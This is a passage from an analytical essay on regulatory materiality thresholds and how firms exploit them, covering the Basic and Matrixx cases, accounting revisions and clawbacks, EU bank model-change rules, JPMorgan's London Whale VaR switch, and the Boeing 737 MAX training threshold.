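|---|---|---|---|
| First exploratory call | 2% | $0.30 | 1% |
| Board instructs an investment bank | 20% | $3.00 | 10% |
| Price and structure agreed | 80% | $12.00 | 40% |

By comparison, a supply contract that is 90 percent likely to go ahead and would add 50 cents to the value of a share has an expected value of 45 cents a share, or 1.5 percent of the price. At the second stage, the merger matters far more to an investor than the contract does, even though the merger will probably never happen. Under the agreement-in-principle rule, the company could have denied the talks at that stage without consequence. Companies could also have put off agreeing on the price until the last moment.

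The same table shows the test's weakness. A manager who wants to keep quiet can estimate the chance at 3 percent instead of 20, which makes the talks as minor as the contract. The Court therefore pointed to evidence that does not depend on anyone's estimate: board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers, and actual negotiations between the principals. To assess magnitude, it pointed to the size of the two companies and the likely premium. It set no figure above which the result becomes material, and it approvingly cited an advisory committee's warning to the SEC against looking for a "numerical formula".

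The Court also rejected the appeals court's view that merger talks become material once a company denies them, because the denial is then false. The justices replied that a false statement is not material if the fact it misstates is insignificant. They sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Basic's denials had been material. *Basic* extended the *TSC* test from shareholder votes to securities fraud in general. The same concept of materiality applies to what AI developers tell investors, including the capability threshold that Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 prospectus.

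### Complaints about a cold remedy

The next proposal for a fixed threshold came from science. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a zinc-based cold remedy, as a nasal spray or gel. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that Zicam brought in about 70 percent of its sales and that doctors had been warning it since 1999 that some users had lost their sense of smell. In September 2003, two University of Colorado researchers prepared a conference poster describing one such patient in detail and ten others. Matrixx told one of the researchers that he had no permission to use the product's name, and he removed it.

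The following month, Matrixx said Zicam was "poised for growth". In November it warned investors that lawsuits over its products could hurt the business, but did not mention that two users had already sued. When a news agency reported in January 2004 that the FDA was looking into complaints, the shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97, or about 12 percent.

Matrixx argued that the complaints were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano (2011)*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected statistical significance as a bright-line test and let the shareholders' suit proceed. In a passage quoted in Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality*, the Court reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so reasonable investors sometimes would too.

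A line drawn at statistical significance would have been awkward. Suppose 1,000 people take a spray and another 1,000 take a placebo, and five people in the first group lose their sense of smell while none in the second do. The usual test gives p = .06, which misses the conventional cutoff of .05. With a sixth case in the first group, p falls to .03. A sensible investor in a company that depends on this spray would not ignore five cases and then sell at the sixth.

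Matrixx had not run such a trial, either. Its head of research told one of the Colorado researchers in 2002 that the company had done no studies of its own, although it had hired a consultant to review the product. Matrixx would have benefited from this under a rule based on statistical significance, because a company can't get a significant result from a study it doesn't run. The same problem can arise wherever a threshold depends on a measurement that the company can choose not to make.

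Drug companies receive complaints all the time, and the Court required "something more" than their mere existence to establish materiality, as HBW Insight (2011) noted in its report on the decision. The source, content and context of the reports all count.

### The 5 percent rule of thumb

For decades many accountants assumed that an error in a company's accounts was immaterial if it changed the relevant figure by less than 5 percent. By the late 1990s some companies were exploiting this assumption. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained in a speech quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* that they "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling." When anyone objected, the companies answered that the amount was immaterial.

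The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company whose errors have together overstated its earnings by 4 percent, or two cents a share. Its managers and auditor conclude that this is immaterial because no item is off by more than 5 percent. The SEC's staff says they may not assume so. They may use a percentage as a first step, but relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

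Two cents a share at 4 percent implies that the company really earned 50 cents and reported 52. If stock analysts had expected 51 cents, the error turned a disappointment into a success. Investors tend to care a good deal about that, whatever the percentage. The bulletin lists other circumstances that can make a small error material:

- It hides a change in the trend of earnings, or turns a loss into a profit.
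- It keeps the company within the terms of its loans or in compliance with regulations.
- It increases managers' pay, for example by qualifying them for a bonus.
- It conceals an unlawful transaction.

In most of these cases, somebody gains from the error. The staff reasoned that a manager who deliberately misstates earnings by a small amount presumably believes the amount will matter to investors. Intent alone does not make an error material, but it can be strong evidence that it is. A manager's stake in the judgment is usually a problem, but here it partly helps the regulator, because a motive for calling an error small is also a reason to doubt that it is small.

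The bulletin also deals with change splitting. Companies must consider errors both individually and together, and a large overstatement of revenue still counts even if an equal overstatement of expenses cancels its effect on profit. Small errors can also build up over the years. If a company overstates its inventory by a further 2 percent of annual earnings each year, each year's error looks small, but after four years the correction equals 8 percent of a year's earnings.

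SEC staff also advised that even immaterial errors may be illegal if they are deliberate, because a separate law requires companies to keep accurate books in reasonable detail. An auditor who discovers an illegal act must ensure that the board's audit committee knows about it, even if its effect on the accounts is immaterial, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

The bulletin is staff guidance, not a Commission rule, and it leaves the percentage open to dispute. Managers whose error exceeds 5 percent of earnings often say that earnings were abnormally low that year. If a company that normally earns $100 million earned only $20 million, a $3 million error is 15 percent of that year's earnings but 3 percent of normal earnings. This argument may well be fair, since a company that barely broke even would otherwise have to treat almost any error as material, but managers make it after they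 have seen the error.

Auditors do not follow the rule of thumb mechanically either. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper examined the materiality figures auditors used, which the audit regulator had made available. Auditors did not appear to simply take 5 percent of pretax income, and their figures varied with the company's income, revenue and assets.

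### Restatements and quiet revisions

When a company finds an error in accounts it has already published, what it must disclose depends on whether the error was material to those accounts. If it was, the company must restate them and file a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for announcing important events, to warn investors not to rely on the old figures. If not, it can revise the old figures in its next regular report without a Form 8-K. Accountants call the first a "Big R" restatement and the second a "little r" restatement, or revision.

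Managers have good reasons to prefer a revision. Restatements tend to bring a fall in the share price, lawsuits and executive departures. Many companies also adopted clawback policies, which made executives repay bonuses based on wrong figures, but these typically applied only to restatements. Under such a policy, an executive who received a $2 million bonus but would have received $1.5 million on the correct figures would keep the extra $500,000 if the error were called immaterial.

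Full restatements fell by more than 80 percent between 2005 and 2019, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*. *Clawbacks* (Dunshee, 2020) cites a count by the data company Audit Analytics in which revisions made up 70 percent of corrections. Better bookkeeping could explain much of this, since it makes errors smaller, and smaller errors rightly lead to revisions. Finding out whether managers were also reclassifying serious errors required comparing the errors themselves.

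In her doctoral dissertation, *Revisions Versus Restatements*, Thompson (2017) assessed the materiality of 2,476 errors that American companies corrected between August 2004 and the end of 2015. The sample had 1,239 restatements and 1,237 revisions. She called an error material if it met at least one of a list of criteria, some based on size and others mostly on the SEC's bulletin. By this measure, 85 percent of the restatements were material, but so were 38 percent of the revisions.

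The second figure needs careful interpretation. Only 6 percent of the revisions involved an error larger than both 5 percent of pretax income and 1 percent of revenue. In 11 percent, the error changed whether the company had met analysts' forecasts. The most common reason, at 24 percent, was an error in a core account, such as revenue or a main expense. Thompson took this criterion from earlier research. A small error may be unimportant even in a core account.

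Her later versions of the study gave different figures:

| Version | Revisions that met at least one materiality criterion | Relation to clawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 dissertation | 38% | Where the rules left much room for judgment, companies with clawbacks were more likely to revise |
| 2019 summary | 45% | Companies with clawbacks reported 70.1% of material errors as revisions, compared with 26.8% for those without |
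| 2023 journal article | 29% | Suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely under the threat of a clawback |

The 2019 figures come from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), and the last row comes from Thompson's *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (2023). The gap between 70.1 and 26.8 percent is large but unadjusted. Clawbacks were spreading while revisions were replacing restatements, so companies with clawbacks might have revised more often anyway. The published article's range of 15 to 29 percent is the safer estimate. That is still a substantial effect for a single incentive, and it was strongest where the clawback did not require misconduct and where the correction significantly reduced past income.

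Two other results in the dissertation fit the same explanation. Companies became more willing to revise errors in the gray area after a 2008 SEC report encouraged more use of judgment. Auditors who specialized in the client's industry were less likely to allow this, but being from one of the four largest accounting firms made no difference.

A more innocent explanation is that managers know things about an error that a researcher's criteria miss, and revise when they know the error is harmless. Thompson acknowledges two earlier studies that tend to support this explanation. Tan and Young found that companies making revisions were more profitable and better governed than those making restatements, while Plumlee and Yohn found that the way companies reported errors reflected the seriousness of the errors, not strategic motives. Thompson replies that private knowledge would not explain why revisions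 become more common when executives have more to lose.

Investors apparently noticed when companies used revisions to correct material errors, but slowly. In the Thompson dissertation, these companies' share prices showed no clear reaction within three days but an abnormal loss of 1.6 percent over about a month. For restatements of material errors, the loss was 3.2 percent within three days. The dissertation and the 2019 summary differ on whether restatements still hurt share prices more than revisions after accounting for the seriousness of the error, so it's unclear from this evidence how much a company's share price benefits when a manager labels a correction a revision instead of a restatement.

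Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021), in *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, examined what supposedly trivial errors reveal about a company. They collected 3,559 corrections from October 2008 to December 2015 that managers had deemed immaterial. Choudhary told the University of Arizona (2021) that such errors are an equal or better indicator of possible problems with audits or financial reporting than the material errors that companies restate. Managers did not necessarily mislabel these errors, since a company with careless bookkeeping will make small mistakes as well as large ones. But investors lose useful information when everything below the threshold goes almost unannounced.

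### Taking away one reward

In October 2022 the SEC adopted Rule 10D-1, which makes clawbacks compulsory for companies listed on American stock exchanges. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any incentive pay from the previous three financial years that executives would not have received on the correct figures, even if they did nothing wrong. The rule covers revisions as well as restatements.

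The executive in the example above would therefore owe $500,000 whichever label the company chose. The SEC kept the definition of materiality but changed the consequence, so at least this reward no longer depends on who interprets the definition. Attaching the same consequence to two categories that are hard to tell apart removes the reason to argue about them, so this looks like a promising remedy for reclassification in general.

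It is an incomplete remedy, however. A company that makes a revision still avoids the alarming Form 8-K, its effects on the share price and the risk of a lawsuit. The clawback rule also exempts a third kind of correction, the out-of-period adjustment, in which the company leaves the old accounts alone and puts the whole correction into the current year. A company may do this only if the error is immaterial to the old accounts and its correction is immaterial to the current ones. An executive worried about a clawback would now want an error treated as an adjustment rather than a revision, which was enough to avoid a clawback before the rule. Thompson's data end years before the rule took effect, so they can't show whether companies have shifted towards adjustments.

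Trotter (2025) argues in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?* that the rule exceeds what Congress authorized. Trotter is a partner at Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies.

### A clock that starts with a judgment

The problem is more urgent when the question is how soon a company must announce a cyberattack, because investors may trade for weeks before they learn of it. In July 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K. It gave a company four business days to report a material cyber incident, including its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The four days ran from when the company determined that the incident was material, not from when it discovered the incident.

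A company that discovered a break-in on a Monday and decided three weeks later that it was material would thus have to report it by that Friday, 25 days after the discovery. The strict four-day limit covered only the shortest part of the delay. Starting the clock at the decision made sense because a company often does not know in the first days after an attack what the intruders took, and starting it at discovery would produce many alarming and mostly uninformative reports.

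To stop companies from postponing the decision, the SEC required them to make it "without unreasonable delay". Its examples of unreasonable delay included a board committee putting off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and a company extending its deadlines for assessing an incident while one was under way. The second example means that a company may write its own assessment procedure but may not change it during an incident.

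The SEC had intended Item 1.05 for material incidents, but several companies used it before deciding whether an incident was material, presumably because companies don't get into trouble for reporting too early. Microsoft did so in January 2024, a week after detecting that hackers had entered its corporate email. It said in the filing that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. That May, the head of the SEC division that handles company filings asked companies to report such incidents under a different item, which covers voluntary announcements, and to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material. He feared that investors would otherwise be unable to tell which incidents were material, a smaller version of the Supreme Court's worry about an avalanche of trivial information.

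In May 2025 several banking associations petitioned the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. They argued that early publicity can help attackers and interfere with the confidential reports that banks already make to their regulators.

### What later review adds, and its price

A court reviewing a disputed judgment afterwards can consider facts that nobody would have written into a rule. In *Basic* it could ask what the board had told its bankers, and in *Matrixx* why a company that expected rapid growth had said nothing about its lawsuits. Managers also have no safe zone just below a threshold. Under a strict 5 percent rule, a dishonest manager would keep a misstatement to 4.9 percent, but under the bulletin that misstatement might attract attention if it earned him a bonus.

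The judge and jury have no stake in the company's share price, unlike the manager who made the first decision. Auditors fall in between because the company pays them, and experiments on auditors suggest that this affects their judgment even when they mean to be fair. The SEC is independent but sees only a fraction of the decisions. It sometimes asks a company for the analysis behind a revision, but its staff generally defer to the managers' arguments.

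This kind of deference considerably weakens the threat. Suppose an executive saves $500,000 by calling an error immaterial, and the SEC successfully challenges one such decision in twenty. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make honesty the better financial choice. Private lawsuits raise the odds of a challenge, but shareholders can only sue over errors they know about, and the quieter form of correction makes errors harder to notice.

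Court review of materiality is also slow. Basic issued its first denial in October 1977, and more than ten years later the Supreme Court sent the case back for further argument about whether the denials had been material. The Matrixx shareholders sued in 2004 and learned in 2011 only that their case could go forward. Shareholders can still receive money for their losses after such a delay, but later review protects people much less well against harm that money cannot repair.

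The uncertainty also hurts honest companies, because they can't know in advance what a jury will consider important. The jury will know how events turned out, so a merger that closed will look more probable in court than it did on the day of the first telephone call. SEC staff encourage companies to discuss unusual accounting questions with them before reporting, which reduces this risk and resembles the FDA's advice to device makers. But a company can hardly do that for every decision, and one that suspects the answer will be unfavorable has little reason to ask.

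A numerical threshold could still help if it were used only to establish that an error is material. The bulletin already denies companies any automatic protection below 5 percent. Regulators could add that any error above a fixed percentage of average earnings over, say, three years is automatically material. After finding such an error, managers could no longer argue that it looked large only because the year was unusually bad. Smaller errors would remain open to judgment. But the rule would force some companies to restate accounts over errors that no investor cared about, the kind of overinclusiveness the Court objected to in *Basic*.

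## Percentage triggers for changes to bank risk models

A bank must cover part of its lending with capital, which is money from its owners that can absorb losses before depositors are at risk. The riskier the loans, the more capital it needs. With a supervisor's permission, a bank may estimate the risk using its own models. In the EU, it then needs approval for any model change that lowers the estimated risk by more than a fixed percentage. These percentages are legally binding, unlike the accountants' 5 percent rule of thumb.

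### Why a lower estimate is worth money

Each loan has a risk weight, and the bank multiplies the loan by this weight to get its risk-weighted assets. If k is the minimum capital ratio, which is 8 percent in the EU before various additional requirements, then

required capital = k × Σ (loan × risk weight).

Regulators fix the weights under the standard approach, but a bank with its own model calculates them from estimates, such as how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose.

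Suppose a bank has lent €16 billion to small businesses and its model gives those loans an average risk weight of 50 percent. The risk-weighted assets are €8 billion, and the bank needs €640 million of capital. If a new model lowers the average risk weight to 40 percent, the bank needs only €512 million for the same loans. It can use the other €128 million to support more lending or return it to shareholders.

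Regulators accept this because a bank knows its borrowers better than they do, and because a uniform weight would require the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for one to a shaky company. The new model may also be right, but the bank benefits as much from a mistaken reduction as from a correct one, at least until the loans go bad.

### The thresholds in EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to credit-risk models by how far they reduce risk-weighted assets:

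| Reduction in risk-weighted assets | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| 1.5% of the whole banking group's total, or 15% of the total for the loans the model covers | Get the supervisor's approval first |
| 5% of the total for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months before the change |
| Anything smaller | Report the change afterwards, at least once a year |

The bank runs the old and new models on the same loans on the same date, so growth in its loan book cannot mask the effect of a more lenient model. Only reductions in measured risk count toward the percentages, which makes sense because a bank has little reason to exaggerate its risk.

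Some changes need approval whatever their effect on the total. Under the 2014 rules, these include a new definition of default, a new method of sorting borrowers into risk grades, and the use of a model in an additional business unit. Others, such as a new data source, need at least two months' notice. The bank itself classifies each change, and the notice period gives the supervisor time to check the classification.

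Take the small-business model again, with €8 billion of risk-weighted assets, and suppose the whole bank has €100 billion. If the change is not on either list, the percentages decide:

| Reduction for this model | Risk-weighted assets removed | Capital freed at 8% | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | €392 million | €31.4 million | Report afterwards |
| 5.0% | €400 million | €32.0 million | Two months' notice |
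| 14.9% | €1,192 million | €95.4 million | Two months' notice |
| 15.0% | €1,200 million | €96.0 million | Approval |

Going from 14.9 to 15 percent frees another €640,000 of capital, but the bank then has to wait for approval. A bank whose draft model produced a 15.2 percent reduction would have an obvious reason to look for a slightly more cautious assumption that brought it below 15 percent. The model would be marginally safer, but the supervisor would lose its right to review it before the bank used it.

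The 1.5 percent threshold means that even small percentage changes to large models can need approval. If the same bank's mortgage model covers €40 billion of risk-weighted assets, a 4 percent reduction removes €1.6 billion, or 1.6 percent of the bank's total, and needs approval. Once a model covers more than a tenth of the bank's total, a change reaches the 1.5 percent threshold before the 15 percent one.

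### When several changes count as one

A bank could try to make a large reduction in two steps. Two successive reductions of 8 percent each require only notice, but together they lower the total by 15.4 percent. The 2014 regulation forbids splitting one material change into several smaller ones and requires banks to choose the stricter category when in doubt.

However, it does not explain how to tell one change from two. A bank that revises its collateral estimates in spring and its default estimates in autumn may have made two separate improvements. Each calculation compares the model only before and after that change, so a series of changes could add up to much more than 15 percent. The FDA's recommendation to compare every update with the original device as well as the latest version would catch this cumulative change.

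The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, has tried to define a single change more precisely. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) requires a bank to combine changes of the same kind to one model, and changes of different kinds made at the same time. A bank that applies a new way of estimating recoveries to some types of collateral first and others later has made one change.

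After banks complained that this was impractical, the EBA added an exception for changes that take more than a year to introduce. If splitting such a change into stages makes the work more efficient and the bank notifies its supervisor of the plan, the bank may test each stage against the thresholds separately. A 20 percent reduction made in two equal stages could then go ahead without approval.

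The draft also treats one change to several models as several changes. Suppose three models each cover €20 billion of the bank's €100 billion, and a change lowers each by 6 percent. Each reduction is €1.2 billion, or 1.2 percent of the bank's total, which is below the 1.5 percent threshold even though the combined reduction is 3.6 percent. The EBA considered adding the effects together but preferred separate assessments because they are less burdensome.

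### Why the EBA wants fewer approvals

The EBA's draft, published on 30 March 2026, keeps the 1.5, 15 and 5 percent thresholds but shortens the list of changes that always need approval. The list still includes fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network. Many other changes, such as adding a new factor to a model, will usually require only notification unless they reach one of the percentages that trigger approval.

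The reason is that supervisors were spending so much time on banks' applications that they had little left to investigate problems they had spotted themselves. Banks told the EBA that some approvals had taken several years, and the delays also held up corrections to faulty models. The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reports that it carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, and that banks' requests for new models or material changes triggered more than 90 percent of them.

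Banks wanted the percentages to become the main test. The EBA estimated that relying on them entirely would have cut the number of material changes by about 70 percent, which it considered too large a reduction. This implies that roughly seven in ten of the changes that needed approval over the previous three years needed it only because of the list, since their measured effect fell below the thresholds. Some banks may have designed changes to stay below the thresholds, but the figure isn't evidence of this, because many changes in those years were repairs that supervisors had demanded, and repairs often leave the total unchanged or raise it.

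The EBA's more basic reason for keeping part of the list was that a redesigned model may produce the same total as the old one today but a much lower one at another stage of the business cycle. A percentage calculated on today's loans would miss this, and lower percentage thresholds would have caught mostly harmless changes. The EBA also rejected a proposal to require approval only for listed changes that exceeded a percentage threshold, because a large reduction that fitted no listed category would then escape review.

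The revision needs the European Commission's endorsement, and in June 2026 the EBA still listed it as not yet applicable. The EBA acknowledges that fewer approvals mean accepting more risk. Regulators are changing the threshold after a public consultation and do not profit from any particular model, so this is much less worrying than a bank adjusting its own limit.

### The London Whale

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed how it measured risk against its own limit. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, had built a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depended on the creditworthiness of companies. Its trades were so large that they became known as the "whale trades", and they lost at least $6.2 billion that year. Carl Levin, who chaired the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the trades, summarized its findings for bank regulators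 in a letter, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013).

The office had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. At a confidence level of 95 percent, losses should exceed the estimate on about one day in 20. In the summer of 2011, the office's head of credit trading, Javier Martin-Artajo, asked its senior analyst, Patrick Hagan, for new models that would produce lower figures. That December, Martin-Artajo proposed reducing the office's risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion by changing models and only $2 billion by changing its holdings.

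In January 2012, the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the bank's for four days in a row. Its staff pressed for approval of Hagan's VaR model, which would lower the portfolio's VaR by 44 percent, according to an email of 20 January. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model despite unanswered questions. The bank switched to it on 30 January, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case. VaR fell by 50 percent, which put the office and the bank back below their limits without selling anything.

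The traders now had room to buy more. Between January and March, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the face value of its contracts. The office would have recorded further breaches under the old model but recorded none under the new one. In May, JPMorgan withdrew the new model after finding that it depended on manually updated spreadsheets with faulty formulas. The office's VaR then nearly doubled.

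Hagan defended replacing the old model, telling investigators that losses should have exceeded its estimate on at least five days in 100 but had not done so once in the previous year. If the old model was that cautious, a careful review might have justified a lower figure, and a third model, introduced in September 2012, did reduce the office's VaR by about 20 percent. But the bank approved the January model during a breach, when its staff already knew that the new model would bring them below the limit.

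The trigger failed because the staff could change how they calculated VaR, the quantity it measured. They did so because nobody could dispute that the office had exceeded the numerical limit. A weak amendment rule let the bank replace the model during the breach, with approval from its own employees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, later found that the review group had little influence. JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that this group had rejected.

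At the end of February, another of the bank's models indicated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year under severe stress. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage", but it was close to the eventual loss.

JPMorgan also argued that, for disclosure purposes, it had not changed its model. In a letter to the SEC, quoted in a news report that Better Markets republished, its former chief financial officer described an "interim change" that the bank had reversed before filing its quarterly report in May, and concluded that there had been "no model change". This argument reclassifies the change after the event, and it would exempt even a change that halved reported risk if the bank reversed it before the next report.

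The EU's percentages apply to credit-risk models, so they would not have covered this portfolio. Trading models have a separate rule, and A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on RTS for materiality assessment for alternative internal model changes* (2025) summarizes the regulation that most recently updated it. An approval requirement for large reductions would have been useful if JPMorgan had obeyed it, but its regulator found that the bank had used some VaR calculations on these same trades without a required approval.

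### Do banks' models understate risk?

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied whether German banks' estimates of default risk were too low when capital requirements depended on them. Germany allowed banks to use their own models for capital requirements from 2007, and the banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. During the transition, a bank estimated the probability of default both for loans it had moved and for loans that still had fixed risk weights, but a lower estimate reduced the capital requirement only for the loans it had moved.

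In that group, more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted. A 2016 working version of the paper put the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage point, which is large for business loans. If a bank expects 15 of every 1,000 borrowers to default, the actual number would be 20 to 25. Loans made under the model-based system also had higher default rates but lower risk weights than other loans. Banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The published version reports that the underestimation was greater at banks that gained more from it.

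Models built on data from calm years would have predicted too few defaults in the 2008 financial crisis. But loans with fixed weights went through the same crisis, so it explains the difference only if the modelled loans were more exposed to it. That is possible, because banks did not choose at random which loans to move first. The higher interest rates also have an innocent explanation. A loan officer may sense that a borrower is in trouble and charge more, while the approved model cannot include that impression.

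Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, largely avoided the problem of comparing different loans by studying American loans that several banks had made jointly, so that each bank estimated the risk of the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Differences in skill could explain some of this, but the pattern held when the researchers compared the same bank at different times. Together with the German results, this makes incentives the most plausible explanation, although neither study shows how much of the bias was deliberate.

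The German data mostly predate repairs that may have improved European models. The ECB reviewed the models between 2016 and 2021, and it reports that this review and a separate EBA repair program substantially improved both the models and banks' internal controls.

### Where the discretion moved

Because of the percentage thresholds, a European bank cannot describe a 20 percent reduction in risk-weighted assets as routine maintenance, and the EBA kept the thresholds even while it relaxed much of the rest of the rules. They are also based on the reduction that benefits the bank, whereas the EU's one-third computing rule for modified AI models is based on the resources a developer puts in. But the bank's own model produces the risk-weighted assets figure, and the research suggests that models can understate risk without any sudden change that would trigger a review.

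Banks also set some of the thresholds. Under the EBA's draft, certain changes to the definition of default need approval if they reclassify a significant number of borrowers. The bank divides the number of borrowers whose status changes by the number of defaults before the change. If it had 1,000 defaults and a new definition adds 60 and removes 40, the ratio is 10 percent. A bank with a 5 percent threshold would need approval, but one with a 15 percent threshold would not, unless the change also reached one of the fixed percentages.

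Some respondents asked for a common threshold, but the EBA thought banks' portfolios and practices varied too much. A bank must tell its supervisor what threshold it has chosen. The 2014 rules required notice before a bank changed its policy, but the draft allows notice afterward. Supervisors can still intervene at any time, but a bank could raise its threshold shortly before a planned change, which is the kind of freedom JPMorgan's staff used. This would be much harder if a new threshold applied only to changes proposed at least a year later.

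In March 2026 the ECB announced that from 1 October it would let banks introduce most material changes soon after submitting a complete application, provided their internal control staff confirmed that the model complied with the rules. If a change lowered risk weights, the ECB would keep them at no less than 98 percent of their previous level until it had investigated on site. In sensitive cases the bank would still have to wait for the investigation before introducing the change.

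In the small-business example, a 15 percent reduction would at first free only €12.8 million of capital instead of €96 million. The bank could use a better model without delay, but it would have much less to gain from a lenient one. But the limit applies only to material changes. A 14.9 percent reduction needs just two months' notice and, unless the supervisor objects, frees the full €95.4 million, so a bank still has good reason to stay just below 15 percent.

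## The pilot-training threshold for the Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing updated its 737 airliner in the 2010s, it designed the new 737 MAX to stay below the threshold at which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would require pilots to train in a simulator. That requirement would have caused delays for airlines, and Boeing would have owed at least one of them a rebate. The FAA itself decided whether to require the training, whereas medical device makers are the first to judge their own changes. But the FAA relied on Boeing to explain what had changed. Boeing had presented one piece of the MAX's software as an addition to an existing system. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed after that software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people.

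### Rules for a changed aircraft

A manufacturer that changes a certified aircraft can apply to amend its existing certificate instead of getting a new one. Under the FAA's changed product rule, a significantly changed aircraft must meet current safety standards in the areas the change affects. The manufacturer can ask for an exception if meeting a current standard would not add materially to safety or would be impractical.

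*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing used these exceptions. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Boeing crossed this threshold openly. It listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous model, the 737 NG, and in July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change. But Boeing wanted to leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. New airliner designs had commonly included one since 1982.

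In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff planned to argue that the system was impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit. They wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception. Some experts told the press that a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It considered the rule effective for individual changes but inadequate for their cumulative effects, their interaction with other systems and the demands they place on pilots. The rule also had no criterion for when a design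 had become too old to support current safety standards. The original 737 dated from 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative.

A separate committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation interviewed experts who thought that a completely new certificate would not have made the MAX safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern alerts. His example is a good one, but it does not prove that a new certificate would have led anyone to find the software fault.

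The FAA decides separately how much training pilots need to move from one model to another, using five levels from A to E. At Level A, pilots only read about the differences. Level B is for differences that have minor effects on procedures, and pilots take a lecture or computer course followed by a test. At Level E, they must train in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, so that pilots of the older 737 could fly it without simulator training. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle had to judge what counted as "minor".

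### What Level B was worth

Boeing had planned to design a new airliner, but its rival Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of the A320 in December 2010. The following spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which an industry analyst estimated would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Airlines could use the same pilots on the old and new 737s with little extra training.

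In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. It also agreed to pay for training beyond ten hours if the FAA required more than that or required a simulator. By January 2017, Southwest had ordered 200 MAX aircraft, with options on another 191, so the rebate could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

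The higher figure includes aircraft that Southwest might never have bought. Southwest had 34 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded the model in March 2019, so Boeing would have owed about $34 million by then. Even so, $1 million per aircraft was a substantial part of what Boeing earned on each MAX, which the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated at $12 million to $15 million.

Delays could have cost more than the rebate. In early 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator and 4,200 pilots for its 737s. If each pair of pilots needed two hours and the simulator ran 20 hours a day, training them all would take 210 days. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, warned in 2015 that requirements above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators.

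In July 2014, two years before the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous model "will not require a simulator course". Two senior managers of the MAX program later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract. But the program's chief engineer, Michael Teal, confirmed that Level B was a design objective, so engineers had to work toward it whether or not they knew about the rebate.

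The Southwest clause was a kind of precommitment, but it penalized Boeing if the regulator asked for more training. It also discouraged some safety improvements, because pilots might have to learn how to use them. In 2013 an engineer proposed an additional airspeed indicator like the one on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. A threshold based on how different an aircraft feels to its pilots gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid visible changes, including helpful ones, and to make unavoidable changes less noticeable.

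### How MCAS changed

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward to keep them off the ground. In certain conditions, the engines made the aircraft more likely to pitch upward, which could lead to a stall. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings and then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the nose rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose back down.

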